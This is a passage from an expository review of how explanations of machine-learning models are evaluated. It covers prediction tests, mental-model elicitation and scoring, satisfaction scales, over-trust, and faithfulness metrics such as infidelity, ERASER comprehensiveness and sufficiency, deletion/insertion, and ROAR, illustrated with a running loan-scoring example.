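Integrated gradients helped people predict the normal model better than simple gradients did, but simple gradients helped more with the model whose behaviour people couldn't guess. Without explanations, participants never worked out that model's odd rule and often gave the true answer instead of the model's.

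Researchers have several ways to make prior knowledge less useful. Hase and Bansal's balancing stops prior knowledge from raising the score, though people may still rely on it instead of the explanation. Lage and colleagues used an invented alien, Baer and colleagues used artificial charts, and Rawshan and colleagues hid the meaning of the outputs by calling them "Type 1" and "Type 2". These tasks isolate what people learn from an explanation, but they leave out the expertise that a doctor or loan officer would bring.

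An explanation can also reveal the answer. In González and colleagues' experiment, integrated gradients raised the share of *true* answers for the normal model from 46% to 88%. The highlights probably showed people where in the passage to look. Limiting both methods to ten words made the comparison fairer, but those words could still include the answer.

Hiding the explanations during the test prevents this, but González and colleagues object that people then have to learn how the model behaves from a few examples, and fall back on their own beliefs when they can't. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants did say they struggled to remember what they had learned.

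Counterfactual tests avoid this problem because an explanation of the original output can stay on screen without revealing the answer for the edited input. Baer and colleagues avoided it by using highlights that showed where to look but not whether the line had a peak or a dip there, so people still had to work out the answer. *CoAX* (2026) tested people both with and without the explanation on screen and included a group that never saw one, a design that can separate what people remember from what they read off the screen. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that leaks and prior knowledge are also a problem when language models replace human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human and language-model participants.

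### Prediction, causes and decisions

Even someone who predicts honestly and correctly may do so for the wrong reasons. If every applicant with a low income also rented their home, someone who believed that the lender penalised renters would predict its decisions just as well as someone who knew about the income rule. A forward test on those applicants could not distinguish between the two people, but a counterfactual test could, by changing an applicant's income while keeping their housing the same.

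Baer and colleagues found signs of this gap. With perfect highlights, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, but only 12 of them could name the rule. The others may have misunderstood the rule or learned to recognise a pattern they couldn't put into words.

People find counterfactual questions harder, at least when they have to come up with the change themselves. Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change one property of a wine so that the network's answer would flip. Those who had learned the weights succeeded 44% of the time, and those who had learned the tree 27%. The task was hard partly because both explanations described simpler models, whose answers flipped at different values than the network's did.

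Better predictions also don't guarantee better decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments on the fat content of meals, people saw the AI's answers explained by either similar meals or lists of ingredients. They predicted the AI equally well with both (64%). But when they made their own decisions, they caught the AI's errors more often with similar meals (63% correct, against 48% with lists of ingredients). A prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it and accept the AI's advice.

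*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on AI-assisted decisions. Adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people given only the advice. The improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk.

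Baer and colleagues argue that helping people predict a model is a minimum requirement for an explanation, because one that can't do so in a simple, controlled task is unlikely to improve real decisions. This seems reasonable for decisions that depend on anticipating the model. But Arora and colleagues' participants learned to manipulate BERT without getting better at predicting it, so an explanation may teach people something even if it fails a prediction test.

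Some users want an explanation so that they can predict what the model will do. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether paying off a debt would get the loan approved. That is a counterfactual question, and a test made up of such questions would measure whether an explanation gives the applicant what they need.

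## What do users come to believe about the system?

People can predict a model's outputs well without being able to name its rule, as some participants in Baer and colleagues' study did. A user's mental model, or idea of how the system works, matters most when something unusual happens, such as when a loan officer has to decide whether to override a surprising score. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say, draw and do.

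Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed a framework that connects explanations to mental models, and mental models to results:

1. A good explanation satisfies the user.
2. A satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model.
3. A better mental model helps the user perform better with the system.
4. It also leads to appropriate trust, so the user relies on the system only when there is good reason to.

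Each step is a hypothesis, and Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that good performance and good understanding do not always occur together. In research by Berry and Broadbent, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or wrong understanding of it. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not necessarily better at predicting it.

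Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring mental models in more than one way. To save effort, they suggest studying the mental models of 10 to 12 participants first. If the people with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. This seems risky with so few people. In a group of 12, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the first study could easily miss a moderate one.

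They also point out that users ask for explanations for different reasons. Their curiosity checklist gives six, including wanting to know what the AI just did, what it will do next, and what it would have done if something had been different. A lender could use its loan officers' answers to choose how to test their understanding. If most tick the last of these three, asking them counterfactual questions would be more useful than asking them to describe the model in general.

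### Drawing out a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues compare methods from psychology, education and other fields for getting people to reveal their mental models. These are some of the main ones:

| Method | What participants do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Say what they are thinking as they work | Rich detail | Transcripts take a long time to analyse |
| Teach-back | Explain the system in their own words | Rich detail, and explaining helps people learn | People can overestimate how well they understand |
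| Diagramming | Draw the parts of the system and how they are related | Thorough, and can show any kind of relation | Drawing takes time |
| Finding planted errors | Look for mistakes in an explanation | Can help people discover their own misconceptions | Researchers have to create the errors, and people may explain them away |
| Prediction | Predict outputs, with confidence ratings and reasons | Quick | Someone has to analyse the reasons and justify the choice of cases |
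| Comparison with an expert | List an explanation's good and bad points, then see an expert's list | Quick | May reveal only part of the mental model |

A prediction task is much more informative when it also asks users for their reasons. Suppose a loan officer correctly predicts, with 90% confidence, that the lender's model will deny an applicant with a missed payment, high debt and low income. If the officer's reason is the missed payment, the officer has a false belief, because this applicant would score 0.9 without the missed payment. The prediction alone would not have revealed that belief.

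Some of these methods may change what they are supposed to measure. Teach-back can improve a person's understanding, so using it before a prediction test can make it hard to tell what the explanation itself taught. Thinking aloud can have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mostly graduate students, talk through their decisions about the fat content of meals. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, whereas most people who made the same kind of decision silently online had preferred lists of ingredients. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations, but with only 11 participants, the difference could also be due to who took part.

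### Scoring a mental model

Once people have described a system, researchers need a way to score their descriptions. Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking both the user's account and an expert's into concepts, relations and propositions, then calculating how much of the expert's account the user covered. Their example is an explanation of a car's cruise control, in which they count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. They print only a few of these, but the six propositions are probably close to this list:

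1. magnet → mounted on → drive shaft
2. control unit → detects → drive shaft rotation
3. control unit → calculates → car speed
4. control unit → controls → electric motor
5. electric motor → connected to → accelerator linkage
6. cruise control → adjusts → engine speed

The seventh relation is "disengage", because the device works until someone switches it off.

Imagine a driver who gives this account: "The control unit works out how fast the car is going. It controls a motor that's connected to the accelerator. If the car goes too fast downhill, it puts on the brakes." The driver's scores would be:

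| | In the expert's account | Also in the driver's | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Relations | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Propositions | 6 | 3 | 50% |

The scores depend on how strictly a researcher matches words. For example, the driver said "accelerator" and the expert said "accelerator linkage". If a researcher rejected that match, the driver's coverage would fall to 30% of concepts and 33% of propositions.

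A more serious problem is that the claim about brakes has no effect on the score. It is false according to another explanation of cruise control by Hoffman and colleagues, in which the device can stop accelerating but never brakes. A driver who expects the device to brake might fail to slow down on a steep hill. Coverage also counts every proposition equally, so a driver who doesn't know where the magnet is loses as much as one who doesn't know that the device tracks the car's speed. A driver who correctly adds that pressing the brake pedal turns the device off gets no credit, because the expert didn't mention it.

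The expert's explanation may not be a good standard either. Much of the wording in Hoffman and colleagues' "expert" explanation also appears in one they wrote as a deliberately bad example for a different test. Anyone using this method should have a second expert check the explanation before scoring users against it.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) accounted for false beliefs by scoring mental models as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. The driver would get 3 − 1 = 2, the same as someone who made two correct statements and no mistakes. Only the driver has a dangerous misconception, so it would be better to report the two counts separately and say what the mistakes were.

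### The satisfaction scale

Questionnaires take much less work than analysing people's accounts. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how far users *feel* that they understand a system, and their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements for users to rate from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether the explanation:

- helps the user understand how the system works;
- is satisfying;
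- has enough detail;
- seems complete;
- tells the user how to use the system;
- is useful for the user's goals;
- shows how accurate the system is;
- helps the user judge when to trust it.

They also made an Explanation Goodness Checklist, with seven similar yes-or-no items. The checklist is for independent researchers or experts to judge an explanation before users try it. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after working with the system.

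To check the scale's content, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Agreement, measured from −1 to 1, averaged 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the 0.50 threshold they cite. They considered this reasonable for a fairly large group. But they counted "useful" as well as "essential" in an item's favour, which made agreement easier to reach. They also dropped a ninth item, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing.

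The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the different items, and values closer to 1 mean more consistency. If all items vary by the same amount, the formula is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. Hoffman and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.71, which would give an alpha of about 0.95 for eight items. An alpha of 0.86 would need an average correlation of about 0.43. Either the items varied by very different amounts or one of the figures is wrong. In any case, alpha can't show that the scale measures understanding, because someone with a confident but false belief might agree strongly with all eight statements.

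Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at their institute rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The higher average is puzzling, since the scale's eight items are worth at most 5 points each, or 40 in total. The volunteers may have used a longer version of the scale or a different scoring system.

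Hoffman and colleagues also report an inconsistent significance test, with *F*(1,6) = .455 and *p* < .08. An *F* of .455 would give a *p* of about .5, while 4.55 would give about .08, so they probably misplaced a decimal point. Even with that corrected, the difference would fall short of the usual .05 threshold. The difference between the averages was large, so the scale can probably detect very bad explanations. But the bad explanations in this test contained errors and irrelevant details, and the scale would be more useful if it could distinguish a faithful explanation from a false one that is equally well written.

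Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later presented their methods in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Silva and colleagues tested a different questionnaire on 286 people and found that its scores correlated with measures of trust and performance. This is better evidence than internal consistency, which only compares people's answers with their other answers to the same questionnaire.

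The statement "I understand how it works" can be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer might agree with the statement because they know where to find an applicant's score. This could be one reason Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people gave higher ratings to explanations that helped them more.

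### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand things better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
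3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to write explanations. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

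*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of AI create the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and it used seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with the facts coloured red or blue to show whether they had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

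The colours came from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. Participants could load more requests and test the model on imaginary borrowers. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this under supervision and 107 did it online. The online group also rated their understanding before seeing any explanations.

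| After participants had... | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seen predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| seen explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| written their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answered prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seen their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations made the online participants feel better informed, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, whose members had spent more time on it. Answering the prediction questions didn't significantly lower ratings in either group, and people became less confident only after seeing how many answers they had got wrong.

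The stronger evidence of an illusion is the mismatch between people's ratings and their scores before they saw their results, since it isn't surprising that people lower their ratings after a bad result. A rating of 4 meant that a person understood the relative importance of the inputs, and both groups rated themselves above 4 after seeing the explanations. Yet the supervised participants answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The study can't show how much the explanations taught people, because everyone saw them before answering the questions.

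In three experiments, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing made people less confident about unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. This complicates the usual account of the illusion of explanatory depth, which is that explaining something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it. A drop in someone's rating of their own understanding may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence. To find out what a loan officer misunderstands about a model, a researcher would still have to look at what the officer says about it.

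### How false beliefs form

Six of Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants thought aloud, which showed how they arrived at some of their mistakes. They looked for patterns in the colours, and most used unusual cases to guide their reasoning. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk. Rules like this sometimes left out another input that had affected the prediction, such as gender. Some participants assumed that an input would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

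The loan example from earlier sections shows how an attribution can encourage a false belief even when its numbers are correct by the method's own definition. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, one adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, then averages how much the output changes when each input joins. For the lender's formula, max(0.1, 0.5*a*, 0.9*bc*), suppose the starting point is an applicant with none of the three problems. An applicant with all three then gets these values:

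| Input | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Missed payment (*a*) | 0.27 |
| High debt (*b*) | 0.27 |
| Low income (*c*) | 0.27 |

Before rounding, they add up to 0.8, exactly the difference between the two applicants' scores. Reducing the debt would lower the applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which is below the lender's limit of 0.6, and the lender would grant the loan. But the applicant might reasonably conclude that the score would fall only to 0.63, which is still above the limit.

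*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary evidence of this sort of confusion. Participants believed that Shapley explanations told them how to get a different outcome, but their test results didn't support this. Counterfactual explanations did help people work out what to change, but made them worse at generalising to other cases, perhaps because they drew attention to the few facts that would have to change.

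Explanations can also mislead people through what they leave out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people's understanding of what an explanation stated and what it didn't. The explanations people found easiest were the ones where they understood the stated information well but did poorly on the unstated information. A test that covers only what an explanation states would miss this problem, so tests should also include questions the explanation doesn't answer, with "I can't tell from this" as an option.

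### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues studied how false beliefs depend on an explanation's soundness and completeness (how much of the system it describes). They built a music recommender and gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs each, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had chosen it.

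The recommender chose songs using 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with only one question. To vary completeness, the researchers changed how many similar listeners the explanations showed and whether they included the system's confidence and a diagram of the whole process.

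Four groups of four or five people received different combinations:

| Soundness | Completeness | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best mental-model scores |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

People who received the two most complete kinds of explanation mentioned more of the inputs that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). Complete explanations give people more facts to repeat, which could explain the first difference but less easily the second. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to strike the best balance.

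Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but their study was exploratory, and its groups were so small that a few unusual participants could have changed the pattern. The results also don't show that unsound explanations are safe. Some people who saw the one-question trees noticed that something was wrong, such as one participant who couldn't understand why the system kept choosing songs for their loudness. People might have believed a more plausible unsound explanation.

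Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though everyone had received a sheet listing all the information the system had about a song. One person had read the sheet several times and still asked whether the system used lyrics. Kulesza and colleagues also cite a study by Tullio and colleagues, in which users of a system that predicted when office workers were available often tried to fit contradictory evidence into their existing mental models. This suggests that researchers should test people's beliefs early, while those beliefs are still easy to correct.

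### Trust and reliance

Hoffman and colleagues object to treating trust as a single quantity that should be as high as possible. A loan officer, for example, may be right to trust a model with ordinary applicants but not with unusual ones. They recommend measuring trust repeatedly, since one strange mistake can make people distrust a system even where it works well. At a minimum, they would ask users whether they trust the system's outputs and whether they would follow its advice.

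What people say about trust may differ from how they rely on a system. Two error rates describe reliance better, which are how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. These rates can be worked out from Buçinca and colleagues' results, because each question about a meal had only two possible answers:

| Explanation | Trust rating (1–5) | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
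|---|---|---|---|
| List of ingredients | 3.68 | 52% | 19% |
| Similar meals | 3.44 | 37% | 22% |

The difference in how often people rejected correct advice was not statistically significant. People also rated their understanding of the two AIs about equally, so a designer relying on those ratings would not have learned that people caught fewer errors with the lists of ingredients.

Explanations helped somewhat. People who saw them answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's advice and 46% for people with no AI. But the simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by always following it.

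Misleading explanations can increase trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it. A developer who chose explanations by how much people trusted the model would have picked the misleading ones.

Research reviews describe similar problems. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including wrong ones. Individual explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites evidence that people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do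 but are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. Results from testing AI researchers may therefore be a poor guide to how loan applicants would respond.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn charts and numbers into fluent text, which people tend to like. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a survey in which people strongly preferred a chart with a written explanation to other formats. The survey measured how understandable people found each format. The paper also notes that there is no standard way to measure how well ordinary users understand an explanation.

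Fahland and colleagues also measured users' perceptions in their study of business processes. Extra information improved perceived fidelity, but how much depended on users' trust and curiosity. These ratings can help a company write explanations that its staff will read, but they can't show whether staff form correct beliefs about the process.

Chatbots may create a stronger illusion of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that a chatbot's confident tone, neat chains of reasons and familiar examples can make an issue feel settled, so people are less likely to check the answer elsewhere. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they know something because they could easily ask an AI about it. Neither paper reports an experiment on how people understand chatbots.

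An experiment could test the first argument by giving two groups the same facts about a model, one in fluent prose and the other in a plain list. Both groups would rate their understanding, describe the model in their own words and predict its outputs. If the prose group gave higher ratings but predicted no better and made no fewer false statements in their descriptions, the prose would have made people feel they understood the model better when they did not.

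## Does the explanation report what the model actually did?

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that most researchers did not say whether they were evaluating faithfulness (how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour or the process behind it) or plausibility (how convincing it looks), and that some confused the two.

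Developers can train a program to explain a model's answers by showing it explanations that people have written. This makes the program's explanations plausible, but nothing connects them to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this kind. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

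### Why people's approval can't establish faithfulness

People who need an explanation of a model don't already understand how it works, so they can only compare the explanation with how they would have made the decision themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heat map for a photo of a bird. If the map looks odd, a viewer can't tell whether the model or the map is at fault. The model may be flawed even when the map looks sensible, because an unfaithful explanation can hide the flaw.

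Comparing explanations with human annotators' highlights has the same problem, particularly when the model's answer is wrong, because a faithful explanation may then have to include something that shouldn't have affected the answer.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although every explanation would be false. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

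Tests that don't rely on people's approval have to rely on assumptions instead. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the existing tests, and set them out without endorsing them:

- Two models that always give the same outputs reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanations.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too.
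- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

All three can fail. The first assumption fails because the lender from earlier sections could replace its formula, max(0.1, 0.5*a*, 0.9*bc*), with a stored list of eight scores, which would change the process but not the outputs. A method that gives every input the same explanation satisfies the second assumption but gives people no information. The third assumption is false for the loan formula, because high debt (*b*) and low income (*c*) raise the score only in combination.

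Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail a strict test eventually, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs. They would rather measure *how* faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. The measures below score the degree of faithfulness of feature attributions and rationales. Free-text explanations written by language models need different tests.

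### Do the numbers match the changes in score?

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures of faithfulness by what each one takes an explanation to claim. One possible claim is that the numbers in an attribution predict how much the model's score will change when the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this into a measure called infidelity:

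infidelity = average of (*I* · *φ* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the input *x*, *φ* is the attribution's list of numbers, and *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set that the researcher chooses. *I* · *φ* is the predicted change in the score, calculated by multiplying the change in each part of the input by that part's number in *φ* and adding up the results. The part in square brackets is the actual change. Lower infidelity is better.

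Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead:

faithfulness correlation = corr(sum of *φ* over *S*, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *S*))

*S* is a group of inputs of a fixed size, and the correlation is computed across many such groups. It is high if removing the groups with the largest total attribution lowers the score the most. Unlike infidelity, it ignores scale, so multiplying every number in the attribution by ten doesn't change it.

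Both measures depend heavily on how many inputs the researcher removes at a time. Take the applicant with a missed payment (*a*), high debt and low income, whose score is 0.9. Removing a fact means changing it from 1 to 0. The table compares three attributions, including the Shapley values from the previous section:

| Attribution for *a*, *b*, *c* | Infidelity, removing one fact | Infidelity, removing two | Correlation, removing one | Correlation, removing two |
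|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.160 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.036 | 0.053 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.147 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Measured by correlation, the attribution in the top row is perfect when the test removes one fact at a time and as bad as possible when it removes two. The missed payment makes no difference while high debt and low income are both present. Once either is removed, only the missed payment keeps the score at 0.5, so it matters a great deal. Correlation is undefined for the Shapley values because they are all equal.

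Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If the changes are tiny and affect one input at a time, the best possible attribution is the gradient. If each change sets one input to zero, the best attribution comes from removing inputs one at a time. If the changes remove groups of inputs with a particular set of probabilities, the best attribution is the Shapley values. The researcher's choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best.

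Larger inputs also have too many groups of parts to test them all. An input with 100 parts has about 17 trillion groups of ten. Bhatt and colleagues therefore test a random sample of groups and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate. Researchers must also decide what replaces a removed part. Some use the average value in the training data, some use values for which the model's output is close to zero, and others generate a replacement with a second model.

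### Removing the reasons, or keeping only them

A rationale contains no numbers, so it can't predict the size of a change. It could mean that the model's output depended on the named inputs, or that those inputs were enough to produce the output by themselves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections, defined a measure for each reading. If *R* is the rationale:

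comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency loss = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Removing a good rationale should lower the model's score (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only the rationale should preserve the score (low sufficiency loss). DeYoung and colleagues call sufficiency loss "sufficiency", which is confusing because a lower number means a more sufficient rationale.

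These are the results for four possible denial notices to the same applicant:

| Reasons in the notice | Score with only these | Sufficiency loss | Score without these | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.9 | 0 |
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.4** |
| High debt and low income | 0.9 | **0** | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Missed payment and low income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.8** |

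If the notice may give only one reason, the missed payment is the better choice by sufficiency, and low income is the better choice by comprehensiveness. Removing the missed payment alone would leave the score at 0.9, so the lender would still deny the loan. An applicant told only about the missed payment might work hard to fix it and still be denied.

When the notice gives two reasons, the measures again rank the options differently. Sufficiency is highest for high debt and low income, which produce the full 0.9 on their own. Comprehensiveness is highest for the missed payment and low income, because removing them lowers the score to 0.1. But the lender grants loans at 0.6 or below, so the further fall from 0.5 to 0.1 doesn't change the decision.

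*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) counts changed decisions instead of changes in score. By this measure, "high debt and low income" passes both tests, "missed payment and low income" passes only the removal test, and "missed payment" passes neither. Counting decisions gives a clear result here, but it would ignore a large change in score that doesn't cross the limit.

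Sun and colleagues also made every method remove the same number of tokens. Explanations that highlight phrases cover more text than those that highlight single tokens, and removing more text is likely to change more outputs, however good the explanation is.

Other measures use an attribution to rank the inputs and then remove them one after another. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such measures for images:

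deletion = average of *s*(*x* without the top *k* inputs), for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

insertion = average of *s*(the top *k* inputs alone), for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

These averages correspond to the area under a curve of the model's score. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good, because the model's score should drop sharply as soon as the important pixels disappear and recover as soon as they return.

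Deletion and insertion scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an attribution ranks the applicant's high debt first, the missed payment second and low income third. Removing them in that order gives scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which average to a deletion score of 0.4. Adding them back in the same order gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which average to an insertion score of 0.4. Rankings that put the missed payment first or last score 0.5 on both measures. Since lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, the first ranking beats these by deletion but loses to them by insertion.

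Similarly, for images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours heat maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread the importance around. In one comparison, making the maps sharper improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

### Plausible words and influential words

ERASER makes it possible to measure faithfulness and plausibility on the same texts, because human annotators had marked the evidence in each one. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in several ways and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. One ranking used attention weights, which the network calculates to decide how much to draw on each word. These are the results for film reviews:

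| Source of the ranking | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | **0.417** | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | **0.187** | **0.093** |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed with the annotators better than LIME did on five of the seven collections, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on all seven. An evaluation that used only the annotators' highlights would usually have picked the less faithful method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, similarly concludes from ERASER that methods with good scores on automatic measures often miss the words annotators chose.

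Some researchers had considered attention weights to be explanations because they are part of the model. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the weights mislead because, by the time the network applies them, its representation of each word already contains information about the words around it. A high weight on one word may therefore reflect information about another.

LIME's advantage may be partly built in, since its own procedure of deleting words closely resembles the test it did well on.

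### Inputs the model has never seen

If a model's score falls after a researcher replaces thousands of pixels in a photo with grey, the missing pixels may have been important. The score may also have fallen because a photo full of grey holes is unlike anything in a normal training set, and the model no longer works properly on it.

The loan formula avoids this problem because all eight combinations of facts describe ordinary applicants. A model with more inputs might not avoid it. For example, if a researcher sets an applicant's number of loans to zero but leaves the total debt unchanged, the altered record describes someone who has no loans but still owes thousands.

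Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network that classified 76.68% of photos correctly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photo with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks they trained from scratch on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photos, and the original network must have failed mainly because it had never seen anything like them.

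Insertion is probably more vulnerable than deletion because it starts from a blank or blurred image, whereas deletion starts from the real image and gradually moves away from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* gives this as its reason for preferring deletion.

Developers can avoid the problem for rationales by building the model in two parts. The first part selects some of the text, and the second is trained to predict from that selection alone, so short extracts are normal inputs for it. DeYoung and colleagues consider such rationales faithful by construction, because they know which words the prediction came from. The rationale does identify those words, but it doesn't show why the first part chose them or how the second part used them. The design may also reduce accuracy. On film reviews, the best two-part model scored 0.92, compared with 0.97 for a different model that read the whole text.

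### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution for existing models is called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

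The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so the grey pixels themselves should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels probably contained information it needed. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and compared each method with a random ranking. They also tested a variant that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, but it barely distinguished between methods.

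The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. The test ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. When the model was not retrained, removing those 12 made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good. When it was retrained, accuracy stayed the same until informative inputs were removed.

Several popular methods did no better than random rankings in the main experiment, which used photos of food, birds and everyday objects. These were gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals along the way. Averaging over noisy copies of each photo, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures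 how much they vary between copies.

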